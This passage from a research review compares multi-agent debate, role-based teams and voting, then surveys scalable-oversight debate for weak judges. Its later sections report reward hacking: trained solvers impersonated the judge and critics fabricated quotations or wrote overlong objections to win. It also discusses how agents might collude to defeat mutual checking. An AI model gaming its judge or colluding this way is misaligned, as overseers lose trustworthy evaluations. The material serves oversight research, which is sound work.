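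### Ten agents, together or alone

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, compared debate with having agents revise their answers alone. Ten copies of a small model, none with an assigned role, answered each question and then revised their answers twice before a vote. In the debate, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and short summaries of their reasons. In a second condition, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In a third, it read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems, to control for the effect of having more text in the prompt.

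| Model and questions | Debate | Revising alone | Reading unrelated reasoning | Tokens, debate | Tokens, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Ministral-3-8B, maths | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard exams | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
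| Ministral-3-8B, hard exams | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hard exams | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Agents that revised alone scored higher in every row and used less than half the tokens, though the two Llama score differences could be due to chance. In five of the six rows, reading about unrelated problems did less harm than reading the other agents' work on the actual question.

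Ministral's collapse in maths shows that a debating group can lose a right answer that at least one member started with. In 100 cases, agents revising alone ended with the right answer while the debating group did not. In 96 of those cases, at least one debater had started with the right answer, and in 56 a majority had.

The improvement here came mainly from revision rather than from the vote. Before revising, none of the ten Qwen agents had the right answer to about 60% of the maths problems, so a vote could have scored at most about 40%. After each agent had revised alone for two rounds, the group scored 61.0%. The first prompt had asked for at most four lines of working, so the models probably gained most from the chance to think further. On the exam questions, a single Qwen agent allowed a longer answer matched the ten solitary agents' score of 66.7% and used only 619 tokens, although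 its prompt also told it to check its work. Asking one model several times can mean collecting independent attempts or having it revise one attempt, and which is better depends on what the first attempt lacked.

The study used no roles, so it can't show that roles fail. But in its groups, exchanging answers did more harm than good and took two to three times the resources of working alone, and roles would have to make up for both. Any panel whose members read one another's arguments also needs extra resources for that reading. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that adversarial roles would lead agents to attack and discard more right answers, that persona prompts would lengthen the exchange, and that agents running on one model would still make the same mistakes if given different prompts. They acknowledge that these arguments are speculative, but other researchers have found that role-based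 panels spoil right answers and share mistakes, which gives the first and third some support.

### Taking the roles out of a team

A more direct test is to keep the agents and remove their roles. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) did this with a common three-agent team. A planner breaks a problem into parts, an executor works out the answer, and a reviewer criticises it and decides whether to submit it. In the version without roles, all three received the same sentence telling them to continue the work, followed by the problem and the discussion so far. The number of agents, their order and the limit on calls stayed the same.

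Removing the roles did not lower the accuracy of the first answer submitted. The team without roles was also better at recovering from a wrong first answer in all five combinations of model and question set. An evaluator that knew the right answer told the team whether its submission was correct and gave a hint if it wasn't. In the team with roles, the reviewer often withheld approval, so that team submitted fewer answers and got less of this help.

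Yang and colleagues then kept the role prompts but forced one model's team to submit an answer every time. The team corrected 61.3% of its wrong first answers, up from 19.8% and about as many as the team without roles. The harm therefore seems to have come from the reviewer's power to block a submission rather than from its instructions to criticise. Few systems have an evaluator that knows the answer, and where a wrong submission is harmful, the designer may want a reviewer that often blocks submissions. Still, a role can change who controls a decision as well as what an agent says, and the whole team's score doesn't show which change mattered.

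Personas alone can also lower accuracy. Ferreira and colleagues gave small models sets of three personas that ranged from nearly identical to highly contrasting. Compared with debate without personas, three near-identical ones lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on school maths, 4.2 on mixed exam questions and 7.3 on commonsense questions. More contrast recovered some of the loss, so the models apparently did worse because they had to play a character at all, not because the personas disagreed. All the personas came from the researchers' unconventional set, so an ordinary job title may do less harm.

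*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) tested a planner and a critic that guided a 7-billion-parameter model. A program searched for better instructions for the two roles but found none that raised performance. The planner, critic and model together used 14 more calls per task than a single agent and succeeded no more often. The paper calls the roles "decorative", but notes that the extra calls left less of the budget for the search, so better instructions may exist.

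### A tribunal against a vote of five

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison between opposing roles and repeated asking. The study used 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. For each claim, the researchers prepared a packet, usually of eight passages, that mixed the evidence recorded for that claim with passages about other claims. Every procedure used the same packet and could not search for more, so no role had more information than another. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information.

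The simplest procedure was a single judge. A second asked that judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and took the majority verdict. The third was a Tribunal, which worked as follows:

1. An advocate proposes findings for or against the claim and backs each with quotations from the packet.
2. A challenger, who doesn't see the advocate's reply, proposes counter-evidence and missing qualifications in the same form.
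3. A program checks that each quotation really appears in the passage cited.
4. An auditor reads the quotations without knowing who proposed them or what they are supposed to show, and decides what each one establishes.
5. The program admits a finding only if the auditor's reading agrees with the proposer's, and derives the verdict from the admitted findings by fixed rules.

If the admitted findings support a verdict, the Tribunal issues a certificate, which contains the verdict with its findings and citations. Otherwise it abstains, which Pavlíček and colleagues scored as "not enough information". They also tested a combination that uses the certified verdict when there is one and the judge's verdict when the Tribunal abstains.

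| Procedure | Right, of 300 | Calls per claim | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B judge | 186 | 1.1 | 3,754 | 46 |
| Vote of five, same judge | 196 | 5.5 | 18,678 | 192 |
| Same judge, with 9B Tribunal certificates | 195 | 4.8 | 21,000 | 157 |
| Qwen 9B Tribunal alone | 164 | 3.7 | 17,244 | 111 |
| Qwen 27B judge | 156 | 1.1 | 3,824 | 123 |
| Qwen 27B Tribunal alone | 156 | 3.6 | 16,709 | 299 |

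The vote and the certificates improved the small judge almost equally, and at a similar cost. The vote corrected 17 of the judge's 114 wrong verdicts and overturned 7 of its 186 right ones, while the certificates corrected 16 and overturned 7. If the certificates corrected and overturned verdicts at the same rates for a judge that was already right about 79% of the time, they would produce no net gain.

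Neither gain is large. Changing only the order of the passages changed whether the verdict was right for 8% of claims, and the study was too small to reliably detect a three-point difference. Voting may not help. In an earlier test by the same team, which used web pages the system had retrieved, a judge was right on 50 of 100 claims when asked once and 48 when asked eight times.

### Why the Tribunal abstained so often

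On its own, the Tribunal was right on 153 to 164 claims, depending on which models filled its roles. Its problem was that it abstained too often. The 9B version issued 166 certificates, of which 78% were correct, slightly better than the 75% for the judge's decided verdicts. But it abstained on 132 claims. Those abstentions counted as right on only 34 claims, while the judge had been right on 63 of the 132.

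Most abstentions happened because the auditor did not confirm the proposers' findings. In the 9B Tribunal, the auditor saw neither support nor refutation in 129 of the proposers' 388 findings and reached the opposite conclusion on another 27.

A rule in the program blocked another 24, and some of those abstentions look avoidable. One claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP. The packet gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%, and three models acting as single judges rejected the claim. In the 27B Tribunal, both proposers and the auditor also agreed that the figures refuted it. The program still abstained because the claim didn't state a time period, and the other versions of the Tribunal abstained too.

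The rules also made one of the four verdicts, conflicting evidence, almost impossible to reach. Only 2 of the study's 958 certificates recorded it, although it was the right verdict for 45 of the 300 claims. The Tribunal's score therefore depends partly on its rules and the mix of claims, so the score alone is a weaker measure of whether its roles can weigh evidence.

### Why the auditor mattered most

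Pavlíček and colleagues assigned models of different sizes to the roles. When they swapped the models that proposed findings but kept the same auditor, the Tribunal's answer changed between right and wrong on 8% to 10% of claims. Reordering the passages had about as much effect on the judge. Replacing a 9B auditor with a 27B one changed whether the Tribunal was right on 19% to 20% of claims. In one version, using a challenger that had been right on only 99 claims as a judge did no visible harm.

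This is because the advocate and challenger can only offer quotations, and the verdict depends on how the auditor reads them. The Tribunal is in effect a second judge that examines one quotation at a time.

One claim was that two named men had thrown bacon at a mosque and gone to prison for eight months. The evidence described the crime and the sentences but did not include the men's names. As a judge, the 9B model accepted the claim, while the 27B model answered that there was not enough information. Both versions of the Tribunal with a 9B auditor certified the claim as supported, and all four versions with a larger auditor abstained.

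A larger auditor did not make the certificates more reliable. With 9B proposers and a 27B auditor, 79% of certificates were correct, compared with 81% with 27B proposers and a 9B auditor. The larger models took the instruction to find support for the whole claim more literally than the human fact-checkers had, but they were not worse at reading evidence. The results don't show that small models generally make better judges, because the researchers had developed the prompts with the 9B model and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

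Pavlíček and colleagues also expected an auditor from another model family to make fewer of the same mistakes as the judge. To test this, they used a measure called error consistency. If c is the share of claims on which two procedures are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected from their accuracy alone, then

κ = (c − e) / (1 − e)

Two independent procedures that are each right on 75% of claims would be both right or both wrong on 62.5% of them. If they were actually both right or both wrong on 85%, κ would be (0.85 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625), or 0.6.

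The 27B Tribunal's certificates had an error consistency of 0.43 with the 27B judge. Replacing the Qwen auditor with a Gemma model from Google gave 0.54, which is no better and possibly worse, because the large Qwen and Gemma models made much the same mistakes when used as judges. Their error consistency was 0.78, compared with 0.52 between the large and small Qwen models. Both large models tended not to decide, and this shared tendency mattered more than which company had built them.

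The most independent combination paired the 27B judge with certificates from a Tribunal that had 27B proposers and a 9B auditor. It gained ten points, the largest improvement in the study, and reached 186 correct verdicts. The 9B judge alone had also reached 186, taking 46 seconds per claim.

### Equal-budget results that favour debate

Some comparisons at equal compute do favour several agents. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) tested 34 configurations on difficult exam and reasoning questions. Debate scored 1.3 points above self-consistency, and mixture-of-agents, in which a model combines several answers into a new one, scored 2.7 points above it. As the compute budget grew, the other methods kept improving after self-consistency had levelled off, especially on complicated tasks.

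This is a good reason not to assume that voting is the best use of every budget. But Pavlíček and colleagues note that the debate's 1.3-point lead is within the study's margin of uncertainty. They add that no arrangement of 8-billion-parameter agents matched one call to a 70-billion-parameter model of the same family. The agents were also copies of one model, so the result is better evidence for combining answers than for assigning roles.

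Using several agents may help most when a single agent does poorly. *PACE* (2026) summarises a study of 260 configurations with tools, in which the gain from adding agents shrank as the underlying model improved and became a loss once that model scored above about 45%. That makes sense if extra agents correct some answers and spoil others, since a better model leaves fewer mistakes to correct. Pavlíček and colleagues describe another study in which a single call did at least as well as five multi-agent designs with the same number of reasoning tokens. The multi-agent designs became competitive only when the researchers heavily corrupted the text the models had to read.

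The clearest example of an adversarial role beating a vote is still Smit and colleagues' result on medical questions, which they got by telling the devil's advocate to agree 90% of the time.

### What the record is worth to a reader

The Tribunal and a tally of five votes are nearly equal in accuracy and cost, but only the Tribunal produces a certificate showing which sentences led to the verdict, so a person can look them up. Professional fact-checkers have asked for automated explanations that identify the evidence and describe what is uncertain or missing, according to research that Pavlíček and colleagues cite.

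A genuine quotation can still be irrelevant to the claim. In one test, the researchers left out the real evidence and kept only the passages about other claims. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, one of these passages named "A prank website called React 365" as the source of an unrelated story. Both proposers quoted it as a refutation, the 9B auditor agreed, and the program issued a certificate. The quotation check worked correctly, since the words were in the packet. Without the real evidence, the 9B Tribunal certified 38 of the 300 claims, almost as many as the 43 that the judge alone decided.

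A correct verdict may also rest on bad reasoning. In the team's earlier test with retrieved web pages, certificates corrected three of the judge's mistakes, but the reasons for two of those corrections were unsound. Nobody has yet checked the findings behind the newer certificates or tested whether they help readers.

A program can also use the record of a debate to decide when to overrule the majority. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three different models debate 1,754 questions as a conservative auditor, a balanced analyst and an intuitive challenger. The models split two to one on 686 questions, and the outvoted model was right on 175 of those. When another language model read the debates and decided whether to overrule the majority, it did more harm than good. A small statistical program did better, using signs such as whether the outvoted model had kept its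 position and introduced new evidence. When its changes affected whether the answer was right, 81.2% were improvements. He and colleagues chose the program's thresholds on the same questions they scored it on, so it may do less well on new ones. It also relied partly on GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments, which add to the cost.

People may be easier to mislead than such a program. Pavlíček and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers judged claims worse after seeing a convincing but wrong explanation than after seeing no explanation. Retrieved passages were a safer aid. If that holds for certificates, the quoted passages and their context may help a fact-checker more than the Tribunal's explanation of them. A single judge could also supply those passages, at about a fifth of the cost.

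## Can opposing roles help a weaker judge check stronger models?

Most of the panels described so far were meant to produce better answers. In scalable oversight, the aim is instead to help a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed doing this by training two equally capable models to argue against each other in front of a judge.

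### A game that rewards winning

Both agents see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Only the winning agent earns a reward, so the game is zero-sum.

In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point in dispute, not compare everything about the two places. An agent that drops its argument and starts a new one loses, on the assumption that both agents are already using their best arguments.

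A mathematical example shows how much a weak judge could learn this way. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge can't check a billion numbers, so Alice must also say how many of the primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half again. After about 30 splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect players, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. If the judge instead checks a written proof from one agent, it can settle only problems in NP, a class that most computer scientists believe is smaller.

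Real debaters aren't perfect, so the proposal depends on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, honest agents will tend to win, and training agents to win will make them more honest. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the premise holds in a particular setting. The proposal also depends on the agents competing and not coordinating.

Only the judge has to be right, so it may be acceptable for debaters to argue an assigned side whether or not it is true, provided that an opponent exposes the false claims. After training, the system can answer questions without debating. In the original game, however, the agents chose their own answers, which could be the same. Many later experiments assigned one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, so there was always an error for the judge to catch.

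### Judges who cannot read the source

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only a few pixels, which the debaters chose. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Early results with text were worse. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports that earlier debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve people's answers to questions about long stories. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had more success with the same kind of question. Their debaters, copies of GPT-4-Turbo, could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not. Each defended one of two answers for three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn. A program marked the quotations that appeared in the story, and the judge was told to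 trust only those. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model defended an assigned answer that was right half the time, and the judge could question the model.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for instance by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate, because it helped debaters arguing for the right answer more than those arguing for the wrong one. More persuasive consultants, however, made judges less accurate. These results are good evidence for Irving and colleagues' premise, at least for questions that a quotation can settle.

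But the judge's weakness was artificial, because it couldn't read the story. A language model that could read it got 92.5% of the questions right without any debate. The debaters may have helped mainly by finding the relevant passages, which is easier than helping a judge follow reasoning beyond its ability.

### Judges who can see the whole problem

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, including some in maths, logic and science where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. The more important comparison, with the judge answering alone, gave mixed results on the text tasks without a hidden source. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better alone. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no reliable difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro,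 which was also the debater, did worse with debate.

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat when researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, because a judge who always agrees with the consultant scores only 50%. Kenton and colleagues therefore also examined "open" consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would choose itself. On the text tasks without a hidden source, the consultant chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed would score 84% without catching any mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use has the same structure as consultancy, since one model defends its answer to a person who knows less.

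In "open" debate, one debater argues for the answer it would choose and an opponent argues for the other answer. Judges agreed with the first debater less often than they agreed with an open consultant. Judges in debate were somewhat less accurate when the model chose the right answer but much more accurate when it chose the wrong one. The improvement on wrong answers matters more if the aim is to avoid rewarding a model's mistakes.

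Judges also did worse when a consultant had chosen a wrong answer than when the researchers had assigned it one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because models make their own mistakes on harder questions, while researchers assign wrong answers on easy and hard questions alike. If so, experiments with assigned sides overestimate how well judges will catch a model's real errors. For this comparison, Kenton and colleagues selected existing sessions in which the assigned answer matched what the model would have said.

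In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, both sides were free to choose what to argue. A model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a copy of it could endorse or criticise the solution before the weaker judge ruled. The table shows how much better the judges did with debate than under open consultancy, measured by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last column shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked something out for themselves.

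| Solver and critic → judge | Task | Change in score (points) | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on prompt | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

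In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 points, and judges rejected about as many correct ones as before. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what it had read. No pairing had one of these conditions without the other, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

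Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Adding a second independent consultant did not reliably help in the code experiments, so the critic's benefit came from more than extra computation.

### Persuasion in place of evidence

A weak judge may reward whichever agent sounds more certain. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tested this with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. One agent explained a correct answer neutrally, and another defended a common misconception emotionally and without expressing doubt. For example, it might insist that sharks can't get cancer because of their unique immune system. A judge running on the same model chose between them and rated its own confidence.

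The judges sometimes chose the falsehood with high confidence. For most models, these confident errors were least common when each agent could write 90 to 120 words. The design favoured the falsehood because the truthful agent was not allowed to argue persuasively and could not reply. The experiment therefore shows that these judges are vulnerable to confident language, but not that they would still be vulnerable in a real debate.

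In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) call it "debate hacking" when agents pursue the goal of the debate at the expense of the truth. In competitive debates, agents misrepresented the task and made overconfident claims. In debates that aimed for consensus, they repeated one another and dropped useful objections.

The researchers proposed a collaborative version in which agents may disagree but are told to add missing evidence, concede correct points, look for weaknesses in their own claims and state how confident they are. The agents debate only when their initial answers differ, and a program checks their quotations.

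Chen and colleagues tested the three versions on responses from GPT-4, some of which contained errors. If precision is the share of flagged responses that really contain an error, and recall is the share of faulty responses that the system flags, the main score is

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

which gives recall more weight. The table shows averages over ten runs, as percentages.

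| Judge and first debater / second debater | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini / Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B / GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini / Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B / Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate made results much worse, mainly because judges accepted faulty responses that an agent had defended. In a single run with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as the second debater, GPT-4o-mini's score fell to 24.9, from 82.2 when it worked alone. Skipping the debate when the agents already agreed improved the results of competitive debate, but they were still worse than those of collaborative debate.

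The gains from collaboration over a single model are small, and it is easy to get a high F2 score. If half of the responses contained errors, a system that flagged every response would score 83%. F1, a more balanced score, was also higher with collaboration, but for the first pair the lead over the better single model was only 1.4 points in one run. Because the judge was the same model as one of the debaters, the experiment is only indirect evidence about supervising a stronger system.

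Chen and colleagues offer a proof that collaborative debate is at least as good as the other two. For competitive debate, they consider the worst stable outcome, in which the judge learns nothing about the answer from the agents' messages. For collaborative debate, they assume each agent's goal is to give the judge information about the right answer. In the experiments, the agents only had instructions to behave that way. The proof therefore shows why such a goal would be useful, but not that a prompt can create it.

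A judge faced with two persuasive sides can also choose neither. In *Debating Truth*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) built DebateCV, a fact-checking system in which one debater supports a claim, another refutes it and a moderator gives the verdict. An untrained Llama-3.1 8B moderator wrongly answered "conflicting evidence" 26.2% of the time, up from 12.6% for the same model without a debate, and "not enough evidence" 9.4% of the time, up from 4.5%.

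He and colleagues suspect that the moderator was trying to avoid contradicting either side. It may also have treated the dispute itself as a sign of conflicting evidence, even though the debaters had been told to disagree about every claim. After the researchers trained the moderator on debates with known verdicts, the two rates fell to 1.5% and 2.0%. Accuracy also rose, but most of that gain came from the training.

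| Llama-3.1 8B's task and training | Accuracy, fact-checkers' evidence | Accuracy, retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone, untrained | 61.4% | 45.6% |
| Moderating, untrained | 68.6% | 53.4% |
| Deciding alone, trained on correct verdicts | 80.4% | 70.2% |
| Moderating, trained on correct verdicts | 81.2% | 67.2% |
| Moderating, also trained to correct its mistakes | 83.4% | 72.0% |

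With similar training, the moderator scored 0.8 points higher than the model working alone on the fact-checkers' own evidence and 3 points lower on retrieved evidence. It scored higher on both kinds of evidence only after extra training on its own mistakes, which the model working alone did not get.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Human supervisors often have views on a question before they hear it argued. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one consultant, all with access to sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

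The published figures imply that, among people with mainstream views, debate corrected 43% of wrong judgements and consultancy corrected 42%. But debate turned only 13% of their right judgements wrong, while consultancy did so for 36%. The opponent helped mainly by protecting people who were already right from a persuasive adviser. For sceptics, debate's final advantage was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

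*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Debate clearly helped the human judges, raising their accuracy from 41.3%, which is below chance, to 57.6%, which is not far above it. People's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

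Combining several people's judgements helped more. The accuracy of a vote weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

The AI judges gave mixed results. When they were not told what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. The small model Gemma 3 4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. The comparison with people is uneven because the larger models started with far more right answers, so they had more room to get worse and less room to improve.

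Carro and colleagues also used instructions to give AI judges true or false beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time when given a false belief, and debate lowered this to 8.1%. Unlike a person with a false belief, the model was instructed to hold it, so it may have been keeping to its assigned role rather than stubbornly resisting evidence.

Discussion sometimes led AI judges on a panel to abandon correct answers, a problem that ordinary voting avoids. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In three-judge panels of different models, lone judges gave up right answers less often (18.7%) than they corrected wrong ones (25.8%), though this reversal could be due to chance at that panel size.

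### Arguments that nobody can check

The prime-counting game works because Bob can find the half of the range where Alice's count is wrong, but in many arguments he can't locate the error. A dishonest Alice could break an easy question into many subclaims that are too hard for either agent to check. Bob may know that her conclusion is false, and so that some subclaim must be false, but if he has to name which one, he loses because he can't tell. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that it arose naturally in earlier experiments.

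Their solution gives the two agents different jobs:

1. The prover, Alice, divides her argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a probability that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim in the same way, until it reaches a question that the judge can answer.

Bob no longer has to find the hidden flaw. For example, if Alice submits a large program with a bug that neither can locate, he can give low probabilities to her claims that the program's parts work. She then has to show that one of his estimates is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without much more computation than she uses.

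However, Bob can also defeat some sound arguments by doubting every step a little. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent subclaims all being true. If each has a 99.9% probability of being true, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%, but if each has a 99% probability, the conclusion's probability falls to about 37%. Few judges could tell whether a subclaim deserves 99% or 99.9% confidence. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if she can find a "stable" argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small changes in the subclaims' probabilities. In the software example, she might provide overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one of them matters little.

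When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects a true conclusion rather than risk accepting a false one. This caution is sensible, but nobody knows how many important questions it would exclude. The exact condition has also proved hard to state. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the paper's main theorem by changing the definition of stability. The result is a proof about idealised agents rather than a test on language models.

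### What the debaters are rewarded for

All the experiments above that used language models as debaters assigned the roles through prompts, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answers. The researchers used an answer key only to measure the results.

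In the baseline, the model earned a reward whenever the judge accepted its solution. It soon learned to exploit the judge, a failure known as reward hacking. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes for the solution, r, and the critic's was 1 − r, apart from penalties for long or badly formatted replies. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. This stability is valuable because nobody can tell when to stop training without an answer key. Some of it may come from slower learning,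 because the debate version used a learning rate a quarter as high and only half of its training examples taught it to solve problems.

The reward mattered more than the instructions. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and others to attack, but both groups learned to attack, and by late in training they rarely conceded anything. Likewise, solvers told to give wrong answers learned to give right ones, because those were rewarded more. The effect of Chen and colleagues' collaborative prompt might therefore not last under training that rewards agents for winning.

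Critics also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, they wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They describe a separate training study by Wells and colleagues in which solvers became more accurate while critics learned to mislead the judge with false objections.

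An alternative is to use an answer key to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this with solutions that no longer changed. The critic quickly learned to recognise wrong solutions but improved slowly at convincing the judge. Better critics may therefore need judges that use criticism better.

### Who picks the side, who speaks last and who checks the quotations

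For a system in use, the evidence favours letting one model choose its answer and a critic decide whether to object. Judges then face mistakes the model actually makes, and a critic with no objection doesn't have to invent one. During training, however, a critic rewarded more for objecting will learn to object regardless of its prompt. Allowing draws did not solve this in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary tests, where debates with draws did no better than training without a critic.

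Speaking order seems to matter less in these debates than it did when agents read a long list of one another's answers. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference between debaters writing simultaneously and taking turns, or between one round and three. Carro and colleagues still used simultaneous turns, because judges in their earlier work had sometimes favoured the second speaker. Simultaneous turns require no extra resources, so they are a sensible default.

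Letting the solver reply to the critic can help when the judge is very weak. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. But the 2026 training study also tested a weakened judge, with its reasoning turned off and its response limited to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, allowing a reply kept the judge reliable for longer and brought accuracy almost up to the level with the normal judge. The reply also gave the solver another chance to use capital letters and accusations.

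Quotations need checking whatever the order. Irving and colleagues describe two agents arguing over whether a coin landed heads or tails. If nobody reveals the coin, the debate is useless, because the judge hears nothing that a liar couldn't also claim. Khan and colleagues' verified quotations gave their judges evidence that a debater couldn't make up, which may explain part of their success. In Kenton and colleagues' test with the weakened judge, critics often made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed.

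A program could have caught the invented quotations by searching the text for them, but it could not have judged whether the solver had misread the problem. A genuine quotation can also be irrelevant, as the Tribunal's mistakes showed.

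## Could agents in opposing roles end up working together?

A critic may approve a wrong answer because it made the same mistake as the agent that proposed it, because it deferred to that agent, or because it had something to gain by going easy on it. Only the third case is collusion, which is coordination between agents, tacit or deliberate, that defeats the purpose of having them check one another.

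### Four reasons for backing the same wrong answer

A transcript that ends in agreement looks much the same whatever caused the agreement. To identify the cause, researchers need an experiment that changes what the agents can see or what they stand to gain.

| Reason | What it requires | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | The agents have the same gaps in knowledge or habits of reasoning | They give the same wrong answer when neither has seen the other's |
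| Conformity | One agent sees another's answer | An agent that stays right when it reconsiders alone switches after seeing the wrong answer |
| Tacit coordination | Each agent gains by going easy on the other and expects the same in return | The agreement ends when researchers change only the rewards |
| Deliberate collusion | The agents know the answer is wrong, share an aim and have reached an understanding | Each gives the right answer in private, and there is evidence of an agreement to defend the wrong one |

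Shared errors and conformity are both common, and earlier experiments measured them directly. Deliberate collusion is the hardest of the three to establish. An agent that gives the right answer in private and a wrong one in public is not necessarily colluding, because it may be deferring to its opponent.

### Why a zero-sum reward leaves nothing to share

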